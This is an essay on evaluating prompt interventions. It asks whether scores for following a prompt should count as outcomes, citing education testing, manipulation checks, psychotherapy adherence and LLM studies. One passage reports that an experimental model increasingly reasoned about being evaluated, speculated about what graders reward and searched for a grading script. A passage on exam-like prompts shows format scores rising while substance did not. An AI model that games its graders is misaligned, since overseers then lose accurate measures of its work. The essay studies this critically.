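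Much of what companies put into prompts and skill files has to be taught in this sense. A model has no information about a particular shop's 45-day return policy unless somebody supplies it, so it is fair for the shop to supply the policy and then test whether the chatbot states it correctly. The three adherence items in the invented study are different because the model already learned the ethical theories in training, and few people who ask whether to report a friend would be looking for the name of a theory.

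### What a broad test can miss

Slavin and Madden concede that an independent test can miss some of what pupils learn. In their biology example, pupils repeat famous historical experiments, and a general science test might "fail to register important learning" from doing so. Gilbert and Soland call such a test under-aligned.

A broad test can be much less sensitive to a program's effect than a test of the skill the program teaches. Suppose a program raises pupils' success on one skill by 20 percentage points, and that skill makes up 5% of a broad test, so the total score rises by one point. If scores on the broad test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the effect size is 0.07, and a trial would need about 3,500 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. On a test of the skill alone, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the effect size would be 0.67, and about 35 pupils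 in each group would be enough.

Cohen (1987), in *Instructional Alignment*, went further and argued that schools should test exactly what they teach. His evidence is that small mismatches between lesson and test lower scores a great deal. In a study by Koczor, one lesson taught fourth-graders only to convert Roman numerals into Arabic ones. Testing some pupils on the reverse conversion made a 40% difference to raw scores. Elia taught 24 rare words to 45 low-achieving fourth-graders in phrases, sentences or paragraphs. The pupils scored 0.91 standard deviations higher when the test presented the words in the same way as the lesson. Cohen puts the effects of ordinary teaching at only 0.25 to 0.50.

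These studies are small (Koczor had 25 pupils), and a critic could use them to argue against Cohen, because a child who can read XIV as 14 but can't write 14 as XIV has learned less about Roman numerals than the matching test suggests. All the pupils in both studies had the lessons, so the results don't show that the matching test would be fair to a control group that had none. Cohen himself said that the "most awesome challenge" in designing instruction is deciding what is worth testing.

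It is unclear how often broad tests miss a real effect. Somers, Zhu and Wong (2011), in *Whether and How to Use State Tests to Measure Student Achievement*, reanalysed four randomized trials in which pupils took both state tests and a test given by the evaluators. Two of the programs targeted a specific reading or mathematics skill, which the state tests couldn't measure directly because separate scores for those skills were not available in every state. Yet one of these programs raised scores on both kinds of test and the other on neither, so the broad and narrow tests led to the same verdict. IES's *Estimating the Impacts of Educational Interventions Using State Tests or Study-Administered Tests* also reports no significant difference between the two kinds of test in three trials, although the evaluators' tests there were standardized and may have been about as broad as the states'. Two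 programs with specific targets are too few to show that the problem is rare.

Adding adherence items is the wrong remedy even when a broad test is too blunt to detect an improvement. If reasoning from a framework mainly made the advice more consistent, the seven quality items might well miss the change. The researcher could then add pairs of similar dilemmas and check whether the model treats both alike. That test would be narrow but fair, because a control model could pass it without seeing the paragraph about frameworks. A larger sample is also easier to get than in schools, since 3,500 more questions cost far less than 3,500 more pupils.

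### When following the document is the aim

Adherence is most defensible as the outcome when a developer wants a model to follow a written specification. Suppose a hospital's rules for its chatbot forbid it to recommend doses and require it to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services. The hospital needs to know how often the chatbot breaks these rules. A rubric made up entirely of the rules has a w of 1, which is not a defect here because the hospital set out to measure adherence.

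Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, present a method for this purpose. It uses the same cycle of drafting, criticism and revision as their training study, but requires no training. The model receives the user's question and a constitution (a list of principles in plain language), then drafts an answer. It rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If every rating is at least 3, the draft becomes the final answer. Otherwise the model writes a critique focused on the principles with low ratings, then revises the answer. The cycle can repeat, but Bell and colleagues ran it once.

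In their example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect the family. The draft lists the kinds of legal seller and advises the user to check local rules. The model rates this draft 2 for considering all perspectives and therefore adds a passage about how attitudes to gun ownership differ between communities.

Bell and colleagues tested the method on three models, using 500 prompts from each of two collections designed to provoke bad answers. They wrote a constitution of twelve principles for one collection and ten for the other, deliberately choosing principles that developers had not trained the models to follow, such as including a historical parallel from outside the West. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it followed each principle, and a 1 or 2 counted as a violation. The baseline was the first draft, so the control answers also came from a model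 that had been given the constitution.

| Constitution | Model | Mean score, draft | Mean score, Reflect | Violations, draft | Violations, Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve principles | GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.55 | 4.65 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Twelve principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2.90 | 4.16 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| Twelve principles | Mistral 7B | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Ten principles | GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.22 | 4.60 | 10.4% | 2.0% |
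| Ten principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.94 | 4.41 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Ten principles | Mistral 7B | 3.96 | 4.18 | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Violations fell in every row. On the twelve principles, GPT-4.1 Mini's mean score barely changed, but its violations fell by more than half. That drop matters more than the mean score to a developer who worries about rare failures.

These results measure conformity fairly well. Fifty people rated a sample of answers, and the judge agreed with them about violations 81% of the time on the twelve principles and 89% on the ten. People agreed with one another about as often (80% and 85%). As in their training study, Bell and colleagues say that they are not measuring general human preference. They also admit that the judge probably favours answers that list each principle, though an answer can conform without listing them.

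### Measuring whether agents follow a skill

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, built a benchmark in which adherence is the whole point. An agent starts with a task and a skill's name, location and short description. It has to recognise that the skill is relevant, open the file and follow the procedure inside. The benchmark contains 79 real skills and 177 tasks. Its trigger score records whether the agent opened the skill. Compliance is the weighted share of required actions that the agent carried out, and boundary is the weighted share of prohibitions that it respected. The overall score is

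skill use = trigger × (0.7 × compliance + 0.3 × boundary)

so an agent that never opens the file scores zero, even if it happens to behave as the skill prescribes.

Han and colleagues count only behavior that a model would not produce by default. They hide the skill and ask whether a strong model, working from the task and general good practice, would still meet a requirement, and they drop the requirement if it would. For example, they don't count limiting how many requests a web service accepts, because many models would think of that, but they do count setting the limit per user instead of per network address, at the threshold given in the skill.

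Han and colleagues reverse Slavin and Madden's first rule, which discards items on material that the control group never had a chance to learn. They keep almost only such items. Each choice suits its purpose. A step that a model would have taken anyway is no evidence that it followed the skill. But these items would be about the worst possible for showing that a skill improves an agent's work, because an agent without the skill would fail most of them by construction. Han and colleagues accordingly leave items about the requested result out of the skill-use score. Their comparisons between models are also fair, since every model has access to the same skill.

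Han and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses (software that manages a model's tools and context), Claude Code and Codex. The highest score was 0.613, for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. In Claude Code, four of the eight models opened the skill on fewer than half of the tasks. One of these, GLM-5.1, opened it on only 32%, but then followed it as closely as any model did, with a compliance of 0.638. Even the best models left out over a third of the required actions, by weight, after opening the skill. Han and colleagues also tried placing the full skill in the prompt from the start. More agents then used it, but agents that used it under both arrangements followed it about equally well in each.

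The scores for individual runs are noisy. When the judge scored 83 runs three times, the intraclass correlation was only 0.530, although averages over about a hundred tasks are much steadier. Five human annotators separately checked a sample of 100 rubric items, with pairwise agreement of 86%.

More adherence is not always better, even for a developer who wants skills followed. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that were close to a skill's subject but did not call for its procedure. Among the six models they tested, those that followed skills best on ordinary tasks tended to be worse at ignoring them on these 53. A benchmark of adherence therefore needs some tasks in which the right response is to ignore the skill.

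### From following a document to being safer or better

A conformity score supports the claim that a model follows the document. To conclude that the model is safer or gives better answers, a researcher also needs evidence that conforming answers are safer or better by some other standard.

Bell and colleagues describe safety as conformance to stated principles, so a model that adheres more closely is safer by definition. But an answer that lacks a historical parallel from outside the West violates their constitution without harming anyone, so halving the violations would not necessarily halve the harm. It is also debatable whether a passage on cultural attitudes better serves someone who wants to know where to buy a gun, especially as the constitution in that example asks for concise answers.

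One of their experiments shows that conformity and safety can differ. They ran Reflect on 500 hostile prompts with a constitution that called for honesty, helpfulness and harmfulness. The answers became more combative, but the model did not comply with the truly harmful requests. The judge still gave the answers 4.68 out of 5 for harmlessness, compared with 4.95 under a constitution that asked for harmlessness. The model stayed safe by not following part of the constitution, so a score for conformity to "harmfulness" would have ranked the safest answers last.

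The missing evidence can come from outside the experiment. Slavin and Madden observe that people who want to change what schools teach usually have to argue from international benchmarks, developments in the subject or philosophy rather than from trials. A hospital can likewise defend its rule on chest pain with medical evidence, and a score for following that rule is then relevant to safety. Bell and colleagues take no position on which principles are correct, so whoever writes the constitution has to argue for its principles.

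Researchers can also measure quality separately from adherence. With the twelve-principle constitution, Reflect left GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy unchanged on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and lowered it by less than two points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. Conformity evidently did not reduce accuracy much, but neither result shows that the answers improved. Following a skill can even do harm. Han and colleagues found that when agents followed one poorly, they completed less of the task than they did without it.

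Showing that conforming answers are usually better would not be enough, because an intervention may raise conformity in an unusual way. Bell and colleagues suspect this happened when they trained models on Reflect's revised answers and then ran those models through the Reflect cycle. The final answers could be worse than those from a model without the extra training. They suggest that the trained models may have learned to mention principles by name, so the self-rating step passed drafts that did not follow the principles in substance.

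### Whether the control model knew the standard

Even the modest claim that a method makes a model follow a document depends on what the researchers told the control model. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 1.68 out of 5 on the twelve principles without the constitution, 4.55 with the constitution in its prompt, and 4.65 with the full Reflect cycle. The 1.68 figure comes from a separate experiment, so the comparison is approximate. A study that compared Reflect with the model without the constitution would have reported a gain of 2.97 points, but 2.87 of those points come from putting the constitution in the prompt.

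Nobody had asked the model for a historical parallel from outside the West, and there was no other reason to include one, so the 1.68 does not mean the answers were bad.

The right control depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to write a constitution should use a model without one as the control. A researcher proposing a better way to enforce a constitution should give the control model the same constitution, as Bell and colleagues did in their main experiment. The choice of control also affects how much training seems to help. A version of GPT-4.1 Mini trained on Reflect's revised answers scored 4.60 without seeing the constitution. That is far above the untrained model's 1.68 without the constitution, but barely above its 4.55 with the constitution in the prompt.

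## The view that adherence is a check, not an outcome

A researcher can keep the three adherence items in the invented study but exclude them from the total, reporting one score for adherence and another for the quality of the advice. Slavin and Madden would allow this.

On this view, adherence and outcome get separate scores because they are different steps in a causal chain. The researcher adds the paragraph to the prompt (assignment), the model follows it or ignores it (adherence), and following it makes the advice better, worse or no different (outcome). The hypothesis that reasoning from a recognised theory improves advice is about the step from adherence to outcome, whereas a high adherence score shows only that the model followed the paragraph.

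### What each pattern of results means

Here are four possible results of the invented study. In every row the control answers score 43.5, as before, with 5% on adherence and 60% on quality.

| Adherence, treated | Quality, treated | Total on the original rubric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 70.5 | The model followed the paragraph and its advice did not improve |
| 10% | 60% | 45.0 | The model mostly ignored the paragraph |
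| 5% | 70% | 50.5 | Something other than following the paragraph improved the advice |
| 95% | 70% | 77.5 | Following the paragraph may have improved the advice |

The original total is 20 points higher in the first row than in the third, although the advice improved only in the third. A reader also cannot tell from the total what improved, because a seven-point rise could mean that quality rose by ten points or that adherence rose by about 23.

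In the first row, the idea failed, at least for this model and these dilemmas. The adherence score makes that conclusion credible because it shows that the model followed the instruction. The conclusion still depends on quality items that could have detected an improvement.

The quality score in the second row is the same, but the researcher has learned almost nothing about ethical theories. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* raises this problem in a meta-analysis of experiments that tried to change how people think about moral dilemmas, for example by hurrying them. If hurried participants give the same verdicts as everyone else, fast thinking may have no effect on moral judgment, or the participants may not have been thinking any faster. Of the 109 effect sizes, 51 came from studies that reported no check, so a reader cannot tell which explanation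 applies to any null results in those studies.

A gain in quality without adherence, as in the third row, suggests that something else in the prompt caused the improvement. The extra paragraph makes the prompt longer and implies that the question deserves careful thought, and either could lead to better advice. A researcher who looked only at quality would credit ethical theory. The model may also have reasoned from a theory without naming it, in which case the adherence items failed to detect it.

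The fourth row is what the hypothesis predicts, but it does not prove the hypothesis. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* (Han and Lee, 2024) describes how a manipulation can change both the intended state and the outcome without either causing the other. For example, the paragraph might make the model name a theory and also make it more careful, and the advice might improve only because of the care.

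When adherence is partial, it is safer to keep every answer in its assigned group. Discarding the treated answers that don't follow the paragraph would bias the comparison, since the model may follow it mostly on clear-cut dilemmas, where its advice would have been good anyway. Comparing the full groups estimates the effect of adding the paragraph, which is what a company deciding whether to add it needs to know.

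Researchers can also estimate the effect of following the paragraph. *Secondary benefits of manipulation checks* notes that they commonly do this by using the check as an instrumental variable. In the simplest version, they divide the gain in the outcome by the gain in adherence. If adherence rose from 5% to 45% and quality from 60% to 64%, the estimate would be 4 / 0.4, or ten points, for the answers that adhered because of the paragraph. This assumes that the paragraph affects quality only through adherence, so the estimate would be wrong if the longer prompt helped by itself.

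### The dispute over manipulation checks

In *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) cite a survey at an international meeting in which more than 75% of social psychologists said a manipulation check was necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment. Hauser and colleagues think this confidence is misplaced.

In *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, Fiedler et al. (2021) defend the check on logical grounds. A hypothesis predicts that a change in one thing will produce a change in another. If the experiment never produced the first change, the hypothesis predicts nothing about the second, and a null result can't count against it. They think this matters particularly for replications, because without a check, a failed replication might mean either that the original claim was false or that the manipulation did not work the second time.

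People who hold this view are also strict about what counts as a check. If participants can recall the instructions, that shows they read them, not that the instructions had the intended effect. A good check also looks for unintended effects. Some experiments have found that thinking about death makes people more politically conservative, but interrupting people in the middle of a task may do the same, so the real cause could be a general sense of incompleteness. Confirming that participants had thought about death would not rule this out.

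Fiedler et al. found 143 experiments in a year of articles from a leading social psychology journal. Half had a check of some kind, but only nine (6%) had what they call a genuine one. That count is probably too strict, because their own breakdown puts another 19% of all the studies, including the correlational ones, in a category for checks that tested the intended change without trying to rule out other changes.

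Hauser and colleagues object that a check can itself act as a treatment. In one experiment they describe, making people sad lowered their ratings of their lives in general, unless the experimenter asked about their feelings before they gave the ratings. The question apparently led them to attribute their mood to the experiment instead of their lives. In other studies, the ease of recalling something affected later judgments only when participants had first rated how easy the recall was, so the check may have created the effect.

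Their second objection is that the relation between the response to the check and the outcome is only a correlation, because the experimenter randomly assigns the treatment but not the response. Some third factor could produce both. Fayant, Sigall and colleagues similarly argue in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* that checks cannot rule out alternative explanations.

Hauser and colleagues would rather test the manipulation in a pilot study, or use a measure that participants don't notice, such as counting how often they write "we" instead of "I". They surveyed 614 articles and found checks in 204. Of those, 180 used a verbal check and never varied its position, so nobody could tell whether it had affected the results. Fiedler et al. also recommend pilot studies and unobtrusive measures, and they don't insist on a check in every experiment once earlier work has validated the treatment.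 The two groups still disagree mainly about whether a researcher with no good check may go ahead without one. Hauser and colleagues would sometimes allow it, while Fiedler et al. think a clever experimenter can always devise a good check.

The first objection largely disappears when the subject is a language model, because a judge can score adherence after the answer is written, when scoring can no longer change it. The problem returns if the researcher asks the model which framework it is using before it gives its advice, because that exchange stays in the conversation and influences what follows. It also returns if the treatment requires a visible sign of adherence. The invented paragraph tells the model to name its framework, and writing the name might change the advice even if reasoning from the framework would not. Asking the model to reason from a theory without naming it would separate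 the two effects.

The second objection applies to models as much as to people. Some psychologists try to answer it with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through the measured state. Han and Lee tested this approach on simulated experiments with 100 participants each, running 1,000 experiments for each of 72 combinations of conditions. The estimates became unstable when the manipulation worked well and the check measured it accurately, because the check then contains nearly the same information as the assignment and the analysis cannot separate their effects.

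The invented study would have this problem. With adherence at 5% in one group and 95% in the other, assignment and adherence have a correlation of 0.9. An analysis that included both would need about five times as many answers to estimate the effect of adherence as precisely as it could if the two were uncorrelated. The adherence score is still useful for telling the second row of the table from the first, but a mediation analysis would add little.

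### What psychotherapy found about adherence and outcome

Psychotherapy researchers have studied how adherence relates to outcome for decades. Many therapies have a manual, and trained raters score recorded sessions for how closely the therapist followed it. They often also score competence, meaning how skilfully the therapist used the prescribed methods. *Treatment adherence* quotes Imel and Wampold, who argued in 2008 that if a specific ingredient is critical to a treatment's success, adherence to the protocol should be related to the outcome.

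Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) pooled 36 studies in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*. The average correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.02 for adherence (32 findings) and 0.07 for competence (17 findings), and neither differed significantly from zero. But the findings varied more than chance would explain, and Webb and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the averages.

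*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated the review with 62 studies. It separated ordinary analyses from those that account for several patients sharing a therapist, who may get better results for reasons unrelated to the manual. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) covered 35 studies of therapy for children and adolescents.

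| Review | Adherence and outcome | Competence and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Power and colleagues, ordinary analyses | 0.06 | 0.17 (significant) |
| Power and colleagues, allowing for shared therapists | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Collyer and colleagues | 0.096 (significant) | Not significant |

Even the largest adherence correlation, 0.096, would account for less than 1% of the variation in outcomes. Power and colleagues found somewhat higher correlations for treatment integrity, which combines adherence, competence and avoiding methods from other therapies. These correlations were 0.15 and 0.23, but they came from only four and three samples respectively, and the studies defined integrity differently.

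These correlations compare patients whose therapists followed the manual more closely with patients whose therapists followed it less closely, so they don't show that the therapies are ineffective. Testing that requires comparing patients who received the therapy with patients who did not.

Adherence also varies little in trials because, as Power and colleagues point out, researchers train, supervise and monitor therapists to make them deliver the treatment in the same way. In the invented study, suppose that following the paragraph raises quality from 60% to 70%, that answers either follow it or do not, and that the seven quality items are independent. The correlation between adherence and quality would be about 0.27 across both conditions, but only about 0.12 within the treated group, where 95% of answers adhere. With 200 treated answers, a correlation that small would fail to reach statistical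 significance more often than not, even though following the paragraph raises quality.

The effect of adherence can also depend on the patient. Collyer and colleagues describe a study in which closer adherence predicted worse outcomes for patients with low motivation and made no difference for highly motivated ones. Another study found signs that moderate adherence worked best, perhaps because a therapist who follows the manual rigidly cannot respond to each patient. A correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, so it can be close to zero if outcomes are worse at both extremes. Measurement adds noise too, because raters in the studies Power and colleagues reviewed scored only about a third of the sessions on average.

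Imel and Wampold therefore draw their conclusion too quickly, but the weak correlations are still a reason not to use adherence as a substitute for the outcome. Decades of trials have not shown that patients whose therapists follow the manual more closely do much better.

### Manipulation validity and outcome validity

Even a high adherence score can mislead if the adherence items measure the wrong thing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) distinguishes two kinds of validity that an experiment on a language model can lack. Manipulation validity is the degree to which the treatment triggers the process the hypothesis is about. Outcome validity is the degree to which the measured result reflects the ability the conclusion is about.

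Lin's example of poor manipulation validity is telling a model that everyone agrees with a statement and then asking for its opinion. The model may agree more often, but not necessarily because of anything like social pressure, which in people works through the wish to belong and the fear of exclusion. The prompt may only make words of agreement more likely, because such words tend to follow such sentences in the training text. For outcome validity, Lin cites a study in which ChatGPT reached expert-level scores on a test of emotional awareness. The test may have measured how well ChatGPT writes about emotions rather than the capacity it measures in people.

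The two terms are part of what Lin calls a dual-validity framework, which combines psychometrics, the study of what scores mean, with causal inference, the study of what conclusions about cause and effect a study can support. Lin argues that research on models needs both because the same output often serves as the measurement and as the result of the experiment. In the invented study, a single answer is evidence both that the model followed the paragraph and that its advice improved.

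The three adherence items are weak evidence of manipulation validity. By the standard of Fiedler et al., they resemble asking participants to recall the instructions. A model could pass all three by deciding on its advice in the usual way, then naming utilitarianism and adding a sentence about maximising welfare. The same doubt applies to personas, which may change little besides a model's tone.

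A better check would look for behavior that the theory predicts and the prompt does not request. The researcher could alter a dilemma so that reporting the friend harms five people instead of one. Advice that follows from utilitarianism should then give more weight to the harm, and in close cases the recommendation should change. The control model would get both versions too, since it might also respond to the numbers. This check doesn't depend on vocabulary, so a judge could score it without seeing any mention of a framework.

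How much this matters depends on the claim. A company that only wants better advice may not care whether the model reasoned from a theory or was more careful for some other reason. The invented researcher does care, because the hypothesis is about reasoning. Lin describes a related trade-off in how much a prompt should specify. A vague prompt may lead the model to do a different task from the intended one, while a very explicit prompt may test only whether it follows instructions. The paragraph about frameworks is at the explicit end, because it dictates the three things the adherence items reward.

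Moving those items into their own column fixes the most obvious fault in outcome validity, but it doesn't guarantee that the other seven items measure the quality of advice well. A judge may reward fluent writing about ethics, just as the test of emotional awareness may have rewarded fluent writing about emotions.

### Guessing what the grader wants

In 1962 the psychiatrist Martin Orne used the term demand characteristics for the cues in an experiment that let participants work out what the experimenter hopes to find. Participants who guess the purpose may change their behavior to suit it, in which case the experiment partly measures their guess. Manipulation checks can supply such cues. Hauser and colleagues observe that a participant who has just watched a film obviously meant to frighten may report fear without having felt any.

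Some AI researchers now argue that language models can do something similar. A model's training text includes descriptions of AI evaluations, graders and reward systems, so the model may recognize a test and infer what would earn a high score. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, would then strengthen this inference wherever the grader rewards something other than good work. This would require only knowledge of how evaluations work and a training process that happens to reward using it, not a hidden goal.

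The main evidence comes from an experimental OpenAI model that Apollo Research and OpenAI examined at two stages of reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities. The share of runs with written reasoning about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6% between the two stages. In some runs the reasoning included speculation about what the scoring would reward, and in at least one environment the model searched for the grading script. These observations fit the argument, but they don't show that thinking about the grader earned the model more reward. All the tests took place in settings that resembled evaluations, so they also can't show whether the habit would persist elsewhere.

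The adherence problem in the invented study differs from demand characteristics because the model doesn't have to infer what three of the rubric's items require; the paragraph states it. But by requesting a named theory and a stated principle, the paragraph may also hint that a demanding reader will judge the answer, and the model may respond with more caveats, more structure and a more scholarly tone. If the judge favors those features, the quality score will rise too, and separating the two columns won't prevent it.

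Hiding the purpose of an experiment, the usual remedy with people, can create a different problem with models. Lin describes a study by Gui and Toubia in which a model predicted whether a customer would buy a product at various prices. When the price rose from $5 to $8, the model treated competitors' prices and other conditions as having changed too, and over part of the range it predicted that a higher price would make a purchase more likely. Telling the model what the experiment was varying made its answers plausible again, but may also have changed how it simulated the customer. The same explanation would have given human participants a strong cue about what the experimenter was looking for.

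In the invented study, the researcher could add a third prompt to help separate the effect of ethical theory from that of an expected grade. This prompt would include a statement that an expert will assess the advice for care and rigour, but nothing about frameworks. If quality rose as much with this prompt as with the original paragraph, the researcher would have no reason to credit ethical theory with the improvement.

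## Whether prompts that change wording change behavior

The three views would differ little in practice if a model's wording reliably reflected its behavior. If the added paragraph made the model weigh the consequences for everyone and adjust its recommendation whenever it made the model name utilitarianism, the three adherence items would roughly track a real change in the advice. Counting them would then do little harm, as long as the change was for the better. But if a prompt can change the wording without changing the recommendation, Slavin and Madden's objection applies in full.

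Because a chatbot produces only words, "behavior" here means what the model decides or gets right, as distinct from how it phrases its answer. Examples are how many cards it turns over in a gambling game and whether its repair to a program contains the needed fix.

### Personality questionnaires and behavior

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models describe their own personalities with how they act. The models filled in two questionnaires written for people: the Big Five Inventory, which covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals.

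The models then did four tasks that psychologists have linked to these traits. In a card game, they were told that a bad card would lose them points and end the game, then chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. In a test of social bias, they assigned pleasant and unpleasant words to two groups of people. To measure honesty, Han and colleagues compared the models' confidence in factual answers with the accuracy of those answers, and checked whether that confidence changed when the models reviewed them. To measure sycophancy, they had the models answer yes or no to moral dilemmas, then posed each dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer, and counted how often the models switched.

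The study tested twelve models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. When the models were given no persona, their questionnaire answers predicted their behavior poorly. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

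Han and colleagues next added personas to the prompt, one agreeable ("You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate") and one disciplined and goal-oriented. They wrote each persona in three prompting styles from earlier research. For each style, they used logistic regression to test how well a questionnaire score or a behavior predicts whether the persona was in the prompt. A coefficient near zero means that the score or behavior is almost no help in predicting this.

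| Persona | Coefficient for the matching questionnaire score | Coefficient for the matching behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

If a model's agreeableness score is one standard deviation higher, the odds that it had the agreeable persona are 37 to 81 times as high. For a sycophancy score one standard deviation higher, those odds are 0.95 to 1.38 times as high. The sycophancy result was statistically significant in some prompting styles but not others, and the risk-taking result was not significant in any.

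These coefficients come from regressions that predict the persona from the measurement, so they don't show how much the persona affects behavior. The two columns also aren't strictly comparable, because the questionnaire regressions used all six trait scores at once and the behavioral ones used a single measure. But the gap between them is too wide for these details to explain.

The questionnaire is close to an adherence criterion because the model reports whether it is agreeable and cooperative after being told in the prompt that it is. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the persona made the models much more agreeable.

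The behavioral result is weaker evidence than it looks. Han and colleagues tested the personas on only two behaviors, and a compassionate character has no obvious reason to abandon a moral judgment because a user disagrees. Even in people, broad traits predict particular acts poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The models they tested are also fairly old, and none was a reasoning model.

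A follow-up by much the same team, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), addressed the problem of broad traits by asking 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in the specific task ahead, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in a game. When the questions and the task came in one conversation, the answers predicted the models' behavior about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs. The average correlation was 0.40, excluding the bias test, while the Big Five scores still did not predict behavior.

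Much of this link depended on the model's earlier answers being in the same conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' self-descriptions were similar in both setups, but their sycophantic behavior in one was unrelated to that in the other. Answering the questionnaire had evidently influenced the behavior it was supposed to predict. Hauser and colleagues warn that manipulation checks can affect people's behavior in the same way.

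Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 character descriptions, or personas, to see whether a stable identity would restore the link between a model's self-description and its behavior across separate conversations. The personas made self-descriptions more consistent in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task. They did not restore the link to behavior in any of the nine models that had lost it, and for honesty the correlation fell further, to 0.38. These correlations measure whether a model's self-description tracks its behavior, not whether a persona shifts behavior on average.

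### Prompts that resemble a marking scheme

A prompt can also hint at how the answer will be graded. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, the same tasks under two kinds of prompt. One resembled an exam, with rubric-like headings and requests to show the working. The other read like an ordinary user's request and usually asked for the answer alone. Fixed-rule programs scored the answers, so no judge could favor a longer or more careful style. The model ran at medium and high reasoning settings.

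There were six scenarios. Each pair of figures in the table gives the medium setting first. Each change is the score under the first-named or more exam-like prompt minus the score under the other prompt.

| Scenario | Runs per prompt at each setting | Change in presentation | Change in substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and dates | 50 | Reasoning longer by 363 and 296 characters | +2 and +12 points |
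| Repairing code | 19 | Correct format up 5 and 26 points | 0 and 0 points |
| Giving references | 20 | More attempts at references | Not comparable |
| Praise for caution or for confidence | 24 | Reasoning longer by 547 and 546 characters | 0 and +12.5 points |
| "Your reasoning will be reviewed" or no such notice | 24 | Reasoning longer by 1,296 and 1,111 characters | −4.2 and +8.3 points |
| Exam headings in Urdu or casual English | 24 | Reasoning longer by 493 and 145 characters | +8.3 and −12.5 points |

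The difference between form and substance is clearest in the code repairs. Both prompts included an instruction to return one marked block of code and nothing else. At the high setting, the model followed it in 14 of 19 cases under the everyday prompt and in all 19 under the exam-like one. But under each prompt, only 8 of the 19 repairs contained the text patterns expected in a correct repair. If a rubric gave half its points to format and half to substance, the inflation formula would put the exam-like prompt 13 points ahead even though its repairs were no better.

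Giving both groups the same formatting instruction would not have prevented this, because both groups already had it. The exam-like wording made the model follow it more closely.

The flat result for substance is imprecise because, with 19 repairs per prompt, the data would be compatible with a real difference of about 30 points in either direction. The pattern check also searches the text of a repair without running it, so it may fail a correct repair written in an unexpected way.

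Some of the study's other measures also overlap with the prompts' instructions. The share of arithmetic answers consisting of a bare number fell by about 40 points under the exam-like prompt, which Ahmed and colleagues interpret as a loss of discipline. But only the everyday prompt had asked for a bare number, so this measure rewards following the control prompt. In the references scenario, the exam-like prompt demanded exactly three document identifiers, while the everyday prompt let the model admit uncertainty instead. Under separate pass rules for the two groups, all the everyday answers passed, although about three-quarters of them contained no reference, and at most 35% of the exam-like answers passed. The scoring did not check whether the identifiers belonged to real publications.

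The arithmetic results are the best evidence here that a change of wording can improve an independent outcome, because style doesn't affect whether an answer matches the key. At the high setting, accuracy rose 12 points under the exam-like prompt. Praise for caution produced a similar gain over praise for confidence, with 19 of 24 answers correct compared with 16 of 24. A real gain would not be surprising, because earlier research found that working through a problem in steps helps with some kinds of reasoning.

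Both gains could easily have arisen by chance, since one is a difference of three answers in 24 and the other is 12 points with 50 runs per prompt. Across the eight comparisons that used an answer key, accuracy rose in five, fell in two and stayed the same in one. Changes in reasoning length were only weakly correlated with changes in accuracy across the arithmetic tasks, at about 0.07 on the medium setting and 0.27 on the high one.

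Praise for caution also halved the number of wrong but confident answers, from eight to four. However, the scoring program counted an answer as confident unless it contained a refusal or a word such as "might" or "probably". A prompt that encourages such words will reduce the count even if the model makes just as many mistakes.

These results come from one model with one random seed, and Ahmed and colleagues list the single model and the modest samples among their limitations. The results show that a change of wording can affect format and substance differently, but not how often this happens in other models.

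### Scoring a prompt by its own rules

In *Empathic Prompting*, Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that responds to the user's facial expressions as well as their words. A camera and commercial software estimate the user's emotion, how strong and pleasant it is, and how aroused the user seems. The system adds these estimates to the prompt. A long system prompt tells the model how to use them. It also tells the model to be calm, curious and non-judgmental, to acknowledge the user's feelings, and to ask questions instead of giving unsolicited advice.

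Stacchio and colleagues had an LLM judge score four candidate models for the chatbot on 21 conversational turns. One of the judge's three metrics, System Prompt Adherence, measures whether the model kept the assigned tone, used the emotional data correctly and avoided the forbidden behaviors. Scores ranged from 0.500 for Llama 3.2 to 0.662 for DeepSeek-R1, all below the 0.8 that the researchers had set as a pass.

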